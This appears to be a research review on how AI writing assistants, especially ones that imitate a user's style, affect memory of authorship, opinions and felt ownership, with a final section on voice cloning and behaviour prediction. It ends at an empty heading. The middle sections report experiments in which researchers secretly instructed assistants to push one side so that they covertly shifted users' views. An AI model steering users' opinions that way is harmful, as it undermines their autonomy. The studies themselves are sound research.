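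Users are more likely to lose trust in an assistant if its tone changes for no obvious reason, or if it adopts ways of writing that they consider their own and unsuitable for a machine. Ana would probably accept "knackered" from an assistant after using the word herself. If she typed "cant do sat, knees gone again" and it replied without apostrophes, she might think it was careless or making fun of her. Replying in that style would be even riskier if she had asked about the dose of a painkiller, because she would want the assistant to sound more knowledgeable than her.

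## Memory experiments on which ideas and sentences were one's own

If an assistant writes the way Ana does, she may later forget which words it supplied. Psychologists use the term cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, for unintentionally presenting another person's idea as one's own. They studied it between people long before anyone tested it with a chatbot.

### Taking turns with a partner

Most of the research uses a task that Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published in 1989. Students in groups of four took turns naming members of a category. Each then tried to recall only their own examples, and finally to think of ones nobody had mentioned. The psychologist Ronald Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian (2014), reports that 75 per cent of the students borrowed at least one example when recalling their own, and 70 per cent did so when thinking of new ones. Nearly all the borrowed examples came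 from other students.

Individual mistakes were much rarer. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that people claimed others' ideas as their own in 3 to 9 per cent of cases. Both figures can be right because each student gave many answers. Someone who gives 16 answers, with an 8 per cent chance of a mistake in each, has a 74 per cent chance of making at least one mistake.

Some of these mistakes may not have been failures of memory. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) point out that Brown and Murphy made students recall as many examples as they had originally given. A student who ran out may have filled the gaps with answers they knew were someone else's. Later researchers let people leave blanks, but people still claimed their partners' ideas.

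People can also plagiarise from a computer. In Marsh and Bower's *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. The puzzles may explain the difference, since a word found in a grid of letters has little connection to the person who found it. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* (Sinha, Singh and Kumar, 2009) summarizes an experiment by McCabe and colleagues in which older adults were more likely than younger ones to claim other people's examples.

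### Does resemblance cause confusion?

The source monitoring framework predicts that people confuse sources more often when the sources are alike. Landau and Marsh (1997), in *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*, studied such confusion with a version of the turn-taking task. According to *The AI Memory Gap*, their participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences from an experimenter, and later misattributed large proportions of the material.

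Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini (1999), in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, found that participants were more likely to plagiarise from a partner of their own sex than from one of the opposite sex. Participants also plagiarised more if they were alone when recalling the ideas than if their partner was in the room.

*Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* (2016), by Hollins and colleagues, repeated the comparison and again found more mistakes in same-sex pairs. But the difference disappeared when participants had to list their own ideas and their partner's at the same time. Thinking about both sources apparently made people check more carefully. If the same is true of writing, Ana would do better to sort a document into her sentences and the assistant's than to pick out only her own.

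Sharing a sex is a crude kind of resemblance, and an assistant that imitates Ana's style resembles her in a different way. In *Reflections of Oneself*, Bergström, Vogelsang and colleagues (2014) measured resemblance in personality. Eighteen people saw words such as "gentle" and "bossy". Either they or the experimenter read each word aloud, and they then judged how well it described either themselves or Barack Obama. After each list, they took short memory tests on who had read a word aloud or whom they had judged it against.

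Afterwards, participants rated themselves on the words they had applied to Obama, and Obama on the words they had applied to themselves. Participants whose ratings of themselves and Obama agreed more closely had been worse at remembering which of the two they had judged a word against (r = −0.53, p = 0.024). Agreement between the ratings was not significantly correlated with memory for who had read the word aloud (r = −0.15).

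The second result matters more for Ana, because she wants to know who produced a sentence rather than whom it was about. However, the study was too small to show that the two correlations differ. Also, the other speaker was the experimenter, so there was no obvious reason for participants' resemblance to Obama in personality to affect their memory of who had spoken.

### Claiming ideas and giving them away

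Asking people to recall only their own ideas can show when they claim a partner's idea, but not when they credit their partner with one of their own. To look for both mistakes, Hollins and colleagues had pairs of students take turns naming items in categories such as fruit and sports. A day later, and again after a week, some tried to recall their own items and others tried to recall their partner's. Lists of the partner's items contained about twice the proportion of items from the wrong source as lists of people's own items.

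People remember their own ideas better, so more of them come to mind whatever the question. The earlier result therefore doesn't mean that people are generous with their ideas. When 19 students listed both sets side by side after a week, they put 17 per cent of their own ideas that they recalled under their partner's name and 22 per cent of their partner's under their own, which was not a significant difference. After one day, the figures were 6 and 9 per cent.

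People also confuse their own actions with a partner's. Lange, Hollins and Bach (2017), in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, had pairs of people take turns forming letters and other shapes with their bodies. The next day, those who tried to repeat their own actions included an average of 8.3 of their partner's, and those who tried to repeat their partner's included an average of 7.7 of their own.

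*Observation inflation as source confusion* (Neszmélyi and Pfister, 2024) came closer to Ana's situation because the partner was software that followed orders. Participants dragged pictures of objects into a box on a screen, told an artificial agent called SAM to do it, or only read the instruction. The next day, 65 of them saw each instruction again and labelled it "performed", "commanded", "read" or "new". They remembered 26.15 per cent of SAM's actions as their own and 25.96 per cent of their own actions as SAM's.

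In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 49 people answered only the question "Did you perform the action?", and they claimed 62 per cent of SAM's actions as their own. The researchers suspect that people who recognised an action but weren't sure who had done it tended to say yes. A declaration form with only the question "Did you write this?" might encourage Ana to make the same mistake.

The dragging was almost identical every time, and even in the second experiment people identified the source of only about half the actions they had seen. Real documents offer more clues about the source. Still, none of these experiments with adults supports a general tendency to take credit. Which mistake people make more often seems to depend on the question and on what they did with the idea.

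### Improving someone else's idea

People become much more likely to claim an idea as their own after working on it. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had students in groups of four suggest unusual uses for objects such as a brick. Immediately afterwards, each student imagined some of the group's ideas and rated them. For others, they wrote down three improvements to suit either themselves or someone over 65. They did nothing further with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall their own original ideas. A second experiment used ideas for improving student life and the city.

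In a full group, each treatment covered 12 ideas by other people. The table shows how many of these the average student claimed.

| What the student did with the ideas | Uses for objects (27 students) | Student life and the city (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Imagined them | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Improved them for their own use | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Improved them for an older person | 1.35 | 1.59 |

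Improving the ideas more than doubled the number that students falsely claimed as their own, whereas imagining the ideas had no significant effect. The effect of improving them did not depend on whom the improvements were for, so students were not claiming ideas merely because they had adapted them to their own lives.

Earlier experiments by the same researchers ruled out some other explanations. In Stark and Perfect's *Elaboration inflation* (2006), people who imagined ideas that somebody else had already improved did not claim them as their own unusually often, which suggests that people have to do the improving themselves. Telling people that judges had rated an idea highly didn't increase false claims either. But people who improved ideas on two occasions falsely claimed up to 13 times as many as people who hadn't improved them, and offering money for avoiding plagiarism did not remove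 the effect.

Perfect and Stark think improving an idea leaves much the same memory of mental effort as inventing one. If they are right, Ana is more likely to claim the assistant's joke as her own after rewriting its ending than after only picturing herself limping to dinner. Most guidelines on AI writing recommend careful editing, but that editing may make users forget where the draft came from.

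### The AI Memory Gap

*The AI Memory Gap* tested this kind of confusion with a chatbot. The researchers gave 184 people in the United States and Britain eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants entered five ideas for each problem, in one to three keywords, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. The chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so participants had help with the idea, the sentence, both or neither.

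When participants had help, they could only paste text from the chatbot and delete parts of it. When they worked alone, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting. The researchers therefore knew where each idea and sentence came from, although a participant could still have suggested an idea to the chatbot before pasting its answer.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. If they remembered working on a solution, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, then answered the same question about the sentence. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first.

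The paper reports that the odds of naming an idea's source correctly were 95 per cent lower when the chatbot supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86 per cent lower in the reverse case. These figures compare each case with ideas and sentences produced entirely without AI. They are easy to misread, because odds are not percentages of correct answers. If p is the probability of a correct answer,

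odds = p / (1 − p).

Without AI, participants identified the idea's source 92.4 per cent of the time, so the odds were 0.924/0.076, or about 12.2. Lowering them by 95 per cent leaves 0.61, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61/1.61, or 38 per cent. Lowering them by 86 per cent leaves 1.70, or 63 per cent. The paper's own estimates differ slightly because of rounding:

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
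|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, they later claimed about six in ten of those ideas as their own, which was less accurate than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the chatbot had written a sentence about a participant's idea, participants credited it with about a third of those ideas. Errors about who wrote the sentences were more even. Participants claimed about a fifth of the sentences that the chatbot had written about their ideas, and credited it with about a fifth of the sentences that they had written about its ideas.

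Participants may have claimed the chatbot's ideas because they had worked on them, as Perfect and Stark's students did. A simpler explanation is that the test showed the sentence but not the original keywords, so participants who recognised their own sentence could have assumed that the idea behind it was also theirs. That assumption would be wrong only when one party had supplied the idea and the other had written the sentence, which fits the results for ideas. Showing some participants only the keywords would help to separate the two explanations.

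No group in the study worked with a human partner, so the six in ten figure also doesn't show that chatbots confuse people far more than human partners do. The figure can't be compared directly with Brown and Murphy's results either, because their students produced answers from memory, whereas these participants had to choose a source for every solution they recognised, however faintly.

### Confidence and guessing

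Participants were nearly as confident about the source of an idea when they were wrong as when they were right. Their confidence averaged 85 out of 100 when they had worked alone and 80 when they had written about the chatbot's idea. In the second case, they were less than one point more confident about correct answers than about incorrect ones.

At the end, they also overestimated how many sources they had identified correctly, by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. These percentages are relative to the actual score, so a person who got 60 per cent of the ideas right would typically have guessed about 67 per cent. People who thought they had done well on ideas had not done significantly better than the rest.

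The researchers fitted a model that separates remembering a source from guessing it. They estimated that participants remembered the source of 39 per cent of the ideas they recognised and 62 per cent of the sentences. When participants had forgotten the source, they tended to guess that ideas were their own and that sentences were the AI's, attributing 43 per cent of ideas and 60 per cent of sentences to the AI.

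One likely reason is that the sentences sounded like a chatbot. When asked how they had decided, 58 per cent of participants mentioned writing style, including tone, grammar, length and whether the English was British or American. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and its only standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." It was not given samples of anyone's writing or told to imitate anyone, so any resemblance to a participant's style came from what that person typed into the chat.

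### The missing experiment

No experiment described here tests whether style imitation makes people misremember more of an assistant's sentences as their own. It is a prediction from source monitoring theory, with some support from the studies of same-sex partners. The model in *The AI Memory Gap* gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If s is the share of sentences whose source people remember and g is the share of guesses that favour the AI, then among the sentences they recognise

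chatbot's sentences they claim = (1 − s)(1 − g)

own sentences they credit to the chatbot = (1 − s)g.

Suppose imitation makes the source of sentences as hard to identify as the source of ideas was. Imitation might affect only people's guesses, or it might also make them remember the source less often. The first row below uses the study's estimates, and the other rows are hypothetical.

| Assistant | s | g | Its sentences that people claim | Own sentences that people credit to it |
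|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary style | 0.62 | 0.60 | 15% | 23% |
| Imitation that affects only guesses | 0.62 | 0.43 | 22% | 16% |
| Imitation that also weakens source memory | 0.39 | 0.43 | 35% | 26% |

If imitation affects only people's guesses about who wrote a sentence, they claim more of the assistant's sentences as their own but attribute fewer of their own to the assistant, and the total number of mistakes stays the same. If it also weakens their memory of who wrote each sentence, both mistakes become more common. The second outcome is quite possible, because some of what counts as memory in the model may be recognition of the assistant's style.

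To find out, researchers could collect several emails from each participant and then repeat the study with three assistants. One would write in its ordinary style, one in the participant's style and one in another participant's style. The third is needed because any unusual style might affect memory, even if it isn't the participant's own. A model could write each sentence once and then reword it in the three styles to keep the content the same. Independent judges would have to confirm that the imitations were convincing, since a poor imitation would make the assistant's sentences easier to identify.

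Participants should edit some of the assistant's sentences and only read others, because the research on improving ideas predicts that imitation and editing would both lead people to claim more of the assistant's sentences as their own. A week later, half of the participants could pick out their own sentences while the other half sorted all the sentences by source. If the findings on same-sex partners extend to writing, imitation should cause fewer mistakes in the second group. The researchers could also tell some participants about the imitation just before the test, to see whether a warning reduces mistakes or only leads people to disown more of their own work.

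The test should include sentences that participants have never seen, some in the participant's own style and some in the chatbot's ordinary style. Participants can't remember writing any of these, so if they say they wrote the ones that sound like them and reject the ones that sound like a chatbot, they are judging by style alone.

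## Experiments on opinions and authorship when AI writes for the user

People's opinions after writing with an assistant are a separate question from what they remember. Ana may forget that her assistant supplied a sentence and still disagree with it when she rereads it. Researchers have studied these opinions mainly with assistants that argue for one side of an issue. They have also studied who people feel the text belongs to and whose name they put on it.

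### Writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic design. It asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like the discussion site Reddit. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had an assistant that used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Whenever they paused for about a second and a half, it suggested a continuation in grey text, which they could accept word by word, ignore or replace by asking for another. For 508 of these people, hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good for society, and for the other 491, that it is bad. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey that included the question they had just written about.

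Independent judges labelled each sentence of the posts. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains only part of the effect. People wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned towards the assistant's side, though about half as much as those who finished in under 160 seconds.

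The effect on the survey was smaller. Among people who had used the favourable assistant, 45 per cent said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. Each assistant moved the average answer by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this with two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions favouring the tests, and some read a list of the model's arguments before they started. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's view than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

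The second experiment addressed a weakness in the original design. Jakesch and colleagues had asked people about their prior opinions only after the writing task, and the assistants had influenced those answers too. Williams-Ceci and colleagues instead recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not.

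The researchers in both studies deliberately made the assistants one-sided, so an ordinary assistant would probably influence any one user less. But Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that a biased model could sway a whole population if enough people used it.

### Awareness and warnings

Few people noticed the bias. Only 10 per cent of those whose assistant shared their opinion told Jakesch and colleagues that its suggestions were not "balanced and reasonable". Among those whose assistant disagreed with them, 30 per cent said this, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. The wording may exaggerate how unaware people were, because someone can find a one-sided argument reasonable. Still, only about a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

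Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to reduce the assistant's effect on people's opinions, since similar warnings have worked against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some people before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither message reduced the change in opinion.

People have to do a lot of work to act on a general warning. If Ana knows that her assistant favours standardised tests, she still has to notice which suggestions reflect this and work out what she would have written without them. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning may need to appear beside the biased suggestion.

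### Persuasion, self-persuasion or confusion?

The simplest explanation is that the assistant made good arguments. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the results, because the posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion should build up gradually. That is weak evidence, since the first sentence could already contain the assistant's words, and the survey measured opinions only at the end. The list of arguments is a better test. If the arguments alone had changed people's minds, reading them in a list should have worked about as well. However, people may have skimmed the list and paid more attention to suggestions that kept interrupting them.

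A second explanation is that people persuaded themselves by writing. They may have adjusted their opinion to match what they had written, or inferred their opinion from it, as Lind and colleagues propose speakers do when they hear themselves. Writing may also have kept their attention on one side's arguments, which psychologists call biased scanning. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not distinguish between these possibilities.

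About 30 per cent of the people in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This seems to count against self-persuasion, but they may have expressed the assistant's ideas in their own words. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the original experiment. They found that people were more likely to write about a topic if the assistant had suggested it, even when the analysis accounted for text that people had accepted directly.

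Source confusion is the least likely explanation for the immediate effect, because people took the survey soon after writing, when most of them could presumably remember which arguments the assistant had suggested. It could matter more once people forget whose arguments they were, through the sleeper effect, but neither study tracked opinions over the following weeks.

A single experiment could test all three explanations. All participants would see the same one-sided suggestions. Half would use them to write a post, and the other half would only correct their spelling, which requires similar attention but no statement of opinion. Everyone would report their opinion immediately afterward and again a month later. Just before the second survey, half of each group would see a provenance record showing which arguments came from the assistant.

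| Explanation | Whose opinions change | Effect of the provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by the arguments | Writers and proofreaders, about equally | Little, because the arguments are as good as before |
| Self-persuasion | Mainly writers, and immediately | Some, if writers decide that the text did not express their own view |
| Source confusion | Anyone who forgets the source, and more so after a month | Large, but only among people who had forgotten |

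The researchers could openly assign a third group a side to argue for in writing. An assigned essay is weak evidence of the writer's own opinion, so this group should not infer their opinion from it. Biased scanning would still affect them, because they would spend just as long thinking about one side.

None of these assistants imitated its users. Imitation should strengthen any self-persuasion by making the assistant's sentences look more like something they would say.

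### The ghostwriter effect

People can also use an assistant's text without feeling that it is theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and uploaded them to a website. They wrote one themselves, could change up to 30 words of a GPT-3 draft for another, chose from three finished texts for a third, and had to accept a single text unchanged for the last. They then said whether each text should belong more to them or to the AI.

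People felt much less ownership of all three kinds of AI postcard than of the one they had written themselves. Yet when they filled in the author field on the website, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI for any one kind, and most of the others gave their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

The mismatch isn't necessarily dishonest. The author field on a postcard seems to be for the sender's name. Some participants also compared the AI to a tool or a human ghostwriter. When asked, 17 of the 30 thought people should not have to disclose AI help.

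The form seems to matter a great deal. In a second study, 96 people uploaded finished postcards and picked the authors from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3". This time, 71 of them credited the AI. When the researchers said a person called Sasha had written the text, 79 credited a human ghostwriter. The two studies differed in other ways, so the list may not account for the whole increase, but adding an option to credit the assistant is easy. Timing matters too. *The AI Memory Gap* points out that journals and courts sometimes ask for such declarations months later, when writers may no longer remember what to declare.

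Draxler and colleagues also tested whether personalising the text mattered. All 30 people in the first study answered 18 writing prompts and supplied five older texts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on this material for half of them. The rest received texts from the ordinary model but believed it had learned from their writing. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much ownership or control they felt.

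This is only weak evidence that imitation has no effect. With 15 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, and the imitation was mediocre. On a seven-point scale, people who received fine-tuned texts rated them 5.07 on average for using words and phrases they typically use, compared with 4.20 among those who received ordinary texts. The design is useful because everyone was led to expect a personalised text, so any difference between the groups would have come from the text itself and not from the expectation.

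### Credit and blame

People other than the writer seem more impressed by personalisation. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, told 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who publishes a blog post after only skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin had produced the post with a standard language model, a model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing, or no model at all. The post either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

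The table shows how far the personalised model's average rating was above or below the others. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Rating for the personalised model | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, compared with a standard model | +14.3* | +17.6* | +5.1 | +17.6* |
| Credit, compared with no AI | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 | — |
| Blame, compared with a standard model | +1.8 | −2.7 | +5.3* | +3.7 |
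| Blame, compared with no AI | +13.2* | +2.7 | +2.2 | — |

(A programming error made the results without AI unusable in Singapore.)

Outside China, people gave Robin considerably more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one. Earp and colleagues conclude that the personalised model earned Robin about as much credit as writing without AI, but the estimates were four to seven points lower in all three countries with data, so a small penalty is quite possible. Personalisation hardly affected blame, except in China, where the effect was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for people's experience with AI and attitudes towards it. British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of model than for using none.

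Robin put no more work into this post with the personalised model than with the standard one, so the extra credit must be for the earlier writing, or for the impression that the post was more truly Robin's. The effect may extend beyond text. In *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* (2025), 774 people in the UK judged identical paintings and gave artists more credit and a stronger claim to authorship if the AI had supposedly learned from the artist's own work.

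These judgements give writers an incentive to say that their assistants learned from their messages. Ana could gain credit by saying so, and she would risk little extra blame if her assistant made something up.

### Suggestions in the writer's own style

Few experiments vary style imitation itself. The most informative recent one is *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), in which 176 people each wrote an email, a project proposal and a cover letter. They wrote the email without AI, but for the proposal and the letter they could ask for AI suggestions of up to one sentence at a time. Half of the participants had given the researchers a writing sample, which GPT-4o turned into a five-point style profile and used when making suggestions to them.

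On a seven-point scale, people's sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the letter. Some of that difference could be due to the tasks, since people may feel more attached to an email than to a proposal. Style imitation raised ownership by 0.43 points. It also increased the AI's share of the final text by about five percentage points, from around 30 per cent. It did not significantly change how much people edited, how hard they found the work or how good the result was.

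Zhang and colleagues see this as a way to preserve authorship, because suggestions that fit a writer's voice feel like an extension of it. By the same figures, people contributed a smaller share of the words with imitation but felt more strongly that the text was theirs, which suggests that the feeling is a worse guide to who wrote it. The feeling of ownership can also rise because people do more of the work, as the title of *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) indicates, but imitation produces some of that feeling without the extra work.

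It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the imitation. Only the people who received personalised suggestions had submitted a writing sample, so they had reason to expect a good match. Draxler and colleagues controlled for this expectation and found no effect, but their study was much smaller. Repeating Zhang's experiment with writing samples from everyone, but personalising the suggestions for only some of them, would show how much the imitation contributed.

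People may accept a text as being in their style even if the imitation is inaccurate. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people writing for occasions where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some of the texts entirely themselves, and for others they supplied the details and then edited a model's draft until it reflected their own style. The researchers used a neural network trained to recognise authors to measure similarity of style.

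Editing made the drafts more like each person's own writing. But the edited texts remained much closer to the model's style than to the person's, and they resembled other people's edited drafts more than that person's unaided work. Some of the gap may come from differences between the occasions people wrote for, because nobody wrote both an edited and an unaided version of the same vows. The participants themselves thought their edited texts represented their style just as well as the ones they had written alone.

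### Accepting a sentence without agreeing with it

People also readily accept AI-written text as an expression of their opinions. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs on political proposals. One of three AI models then wrote another paragraph based on the writer's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full text. The writers had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 per cent of the time, and usually very little. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

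Other people who read both versions rated the writers as sounding 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, out of 100, in the AI's version. Most writers had said they would not want an AI to make them seem more extreme. Warning a new group about such changes did not affect how often they edited or which version they preferred.

The comparison does not prove that the AI's paragraphs were unfaithful, because someone who writes hesitantly about a firm belief might come across more accurately with help. That explanation fits a further experiment less well. The researchers had the model write several versions and selected the one they predicted would come closest to the stance in the writer's own paragraph. This halved the exaggeration, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text fell from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent. The selected versions also made writers seem less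 clear and confident, so people may have accepted a stronger opinion than their own to sound better.

Interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest how this happens. The researchers showed 19 people replays of their writing sessions and asked what they had been thinking at each suggestion. Many had accepted a sentence because they agreed with it, but for some, agreement meant only that they saw nothing wrong with it. One said the suggestions "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". People still felt in control, because they could always have deleted the text.

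Suppose Ana's neighbours are discussing whether to close their road to through traffic, and she has no firm opinion. She starts writing them a message, and her assistant suggests "honestly it'd finish off the shops". She sends it because it sounds like her and she can't think of an objection, but she hasn't considered whether the shops depend on passing drivers. If she would be unhappy to learn that she turned against the plan because the assistant imitated her style well, her autonomy has suffered.

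An unfamiliar style can prevent this. Some of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees rejected acceptable suggestions because they wanted to express the point in their own way, and so had to decide what their point was. An assistant that already writes in Ana's style removes that reason to stop and decide what her point is. The additional text that Zhang's participants accepted might include sentences of this kind, but the study did not measure whether they believed them.

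Imitating a user's style could also help the text reflect their opinions accurately. Zhang and colleagues found that generic suggestions sometimes expressed more confidence than the writer's surrounding text, while personalised ones could preserve habits such as hedging. If Ana usually writes "I think" and "probably", an assistant that leaves these out makes her sound more certain than she is.

To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could record people's opinions on a range of claims some weeks in advance. An assistant would then suggest claims that each person had mildly disagreed with, written either in that person's style or in another participant's. Later, people would say whether they agreed with the same claims in plain wording. If they accepted more of the claims written in their own style but still rejected the plain versions, they would have accepted them because of how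 they sounded. If they agreed with the plain versions too, the imitation would have changed their minds.

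## Existing systems: fidelity tests, products and incidents

Zhou and colleagues compared voice clones with recordings of the people they imitated and found that the clones sounded warmer, more authoritative and more like native speakers of English. The researchers call this style transfer, because the software changes a speaker's manner when it is supposed to copy it.

### Warmer, more polished voices

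The researchers recorded 86 adults in the United States who were not native speakers of English. They came from 22 language backgrounds and reported accents ranging from none to strong. Each read aloud a standard passage of up to nine sentences. The researchers then cloned the voices with ElevenLabs V3, a commercial product, and two open-source systems, Chatterbox and Coqui-XTTS. Each system used a recording of one sentence to generate the next sentence in the speaker's voice. The researchers could then compare the clone with the speaker's own reading of that next sentence, which the system had not received.

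The 177 raters were people in the United States who spoke only English. In each session, a rater heard ten recordings and the ten matching clones in random order, without knowing which were which, and scored them from 1 to 5. The average warmth score was 2.4 for the recordings and 2.8 for the clones. The clones also scored higher for authority, having a "customer service voice" and sounding human. Raters said they would trust instructions from the clones more and would be more comfortable having an intimate conversation with them. These differences appeared with all three systems and with both men's and women's voices.

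The systems still changed the voices in the same way when given longer samples of seven sentences, or about 37 seconds of speech. The settings did not cause the changes either, since the defaults already favoured a close likeness over expressiveness.

The loss of accent may explain much of the extra trust. Software that sorts speech into 16 English accents placed every Coqui-XTTS clone in a dominant group that includes American, British and Australian English. Zhou and colleagues suspect that listeners expect a human voice to be fluent and standard. If so, raters who spoke only English may have preferred the clones because they sounded less foreign, and a native speaker's clone might gain much less trust. Cloning native speakers' voices with the same three systems would test this.

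The clones were also harder to tell apart. The researchers trained a program on five sentences from each of 43 speakers and tested it on each speaker's remaining four. It identified the right speaker 85 per cent of the time with recordings and 53 per cent with clones, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. It also mistook women for men in 17.2 per cent of cases with clones and 7.4 per cent with recordings.

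Some of that drop may be due to recording conditions rather than the voices. The program relied on measures such as loudness and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which also reflect the microphone and the room. Each speaker's recordings presumably came from one microphone in one room, which would have helped the program, and a clone may not reproduce the effects of that setup. The accent results are better evidence that the voices themselves became more alike.

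In a further test, the researchers used Chatterbox to clone the 43 voices, then cloned the clones, and so on for 50 rounds. The voices rose in pitch and became more alike, whereas random errors would have scattered them around the originals. People are unlikely to clone their own voice repeatedly like this, but the result confirms that the software shifts voices in a particular direction.

People who know the speaker may not welcome the change. In the study by Rosi and colleagues, strangers tended to prefer clones to recordings, while the speakers and their friends did not. Tom knows how Ana sounds when she turns down an invitation, so a version that sounds slightly like customer service could strike him as odd, while a new landlord might find her pleasant.

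Ana herself might still confide in the clone. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Mogi, Akahori and Yamashita (2026) in which people disclosed more to a chatbot with a clone of their own voice than to one with a clone of a relative's or stranger's voice. Disclosure is closer to reliance than a trust rating is, because the user gives away information.

### How well models copy written style

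Tests of written style show a similar pull towards the standard. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave language models a few samples of a person's writing and asked for more in the same style. The samples came from more than 400 real authors and included news, email, forum posts and blogs. Software then checked whether each new text could pass for the author's work and whether it looked machine-made. The models came reasonably close in news and email but struggled with the more informal forum posts and blogs.

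News and email have conventions that most writers follow, so a model can reproduce much of how a person writes in them by following the same conventions. Ana's message to Tom is more like a forum post, with no greeting, two short sentences and a joke. An assistant will therefore probably imitate her better in a letter to her landlord, where her style matters least, than in a message to Tom.

Baumler and colleagues found that editing doesn't fully close the gap. Cloned voices and imitated prose may also share a bias. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-written paragraphs made people seem more confident in their opinions, much as cloning made Zhou's speakers sound more authoritative. An assistant that wrote and spoke for Ana might make her seem more confident in her opinions and sound more authoritative.

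### Predicting what someone would say

An imitation can also get the style right and the substance wrong, for example by joking about the knee when Ana would have apologised. In *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can predict the purpose of a particular person's next remark in a conversation, such as playing down distress, rather than its wording.

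Fourteen people wore smartwatches that recorded their conversations for seven to ten days, producing more than 1,000 hours of speech. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each person's transcripts into rules, each with a situation, a habit and an exception. In one example, a person deflects when someone in authority challenges them but not when a peer does. The model then read the start of a conversation, selected the rules that applied and predicted the person's next move.

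A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored how well each prediction fitted what the person had actually done, from 0 to 1:

| Information available to Gemini | Average score |
|---|---|
| The current conversation only | 0.463 |
| The current conversation and the person's earlier transcripts | 0.502 |
| The current conversation and rules about that person | 0.597 |
| The current conversation and rules about a different participant | 0.460 |

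The last row matters most because it suggests the rules helped by capturing something specific to each person. Human raters also favoured the rules, ranking predictions made with them first in 43 per cent of comparisons among four methods. However, the scores are not percentages of correct predictions, and an average of 0.597 leaves much room for an assistant to write things the user would not say.

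Greater fidelity could sometimes mean less autonomy. When participants reviewed the rules, they marked 114 of them as habits they wanted to change. Samaradivakara and colleagues hope that a future assistant could use such predictions to warn people before they repeat a habit. An assistant that wrote on their behalf from the same rules would repeat the habit for them. If Ana tends to make excuses instead of telling Tom she is annoyed with him, a faithful imitation makes the excuse, even if she has resolved to be more direct.

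### Drifting towards the user without instructions

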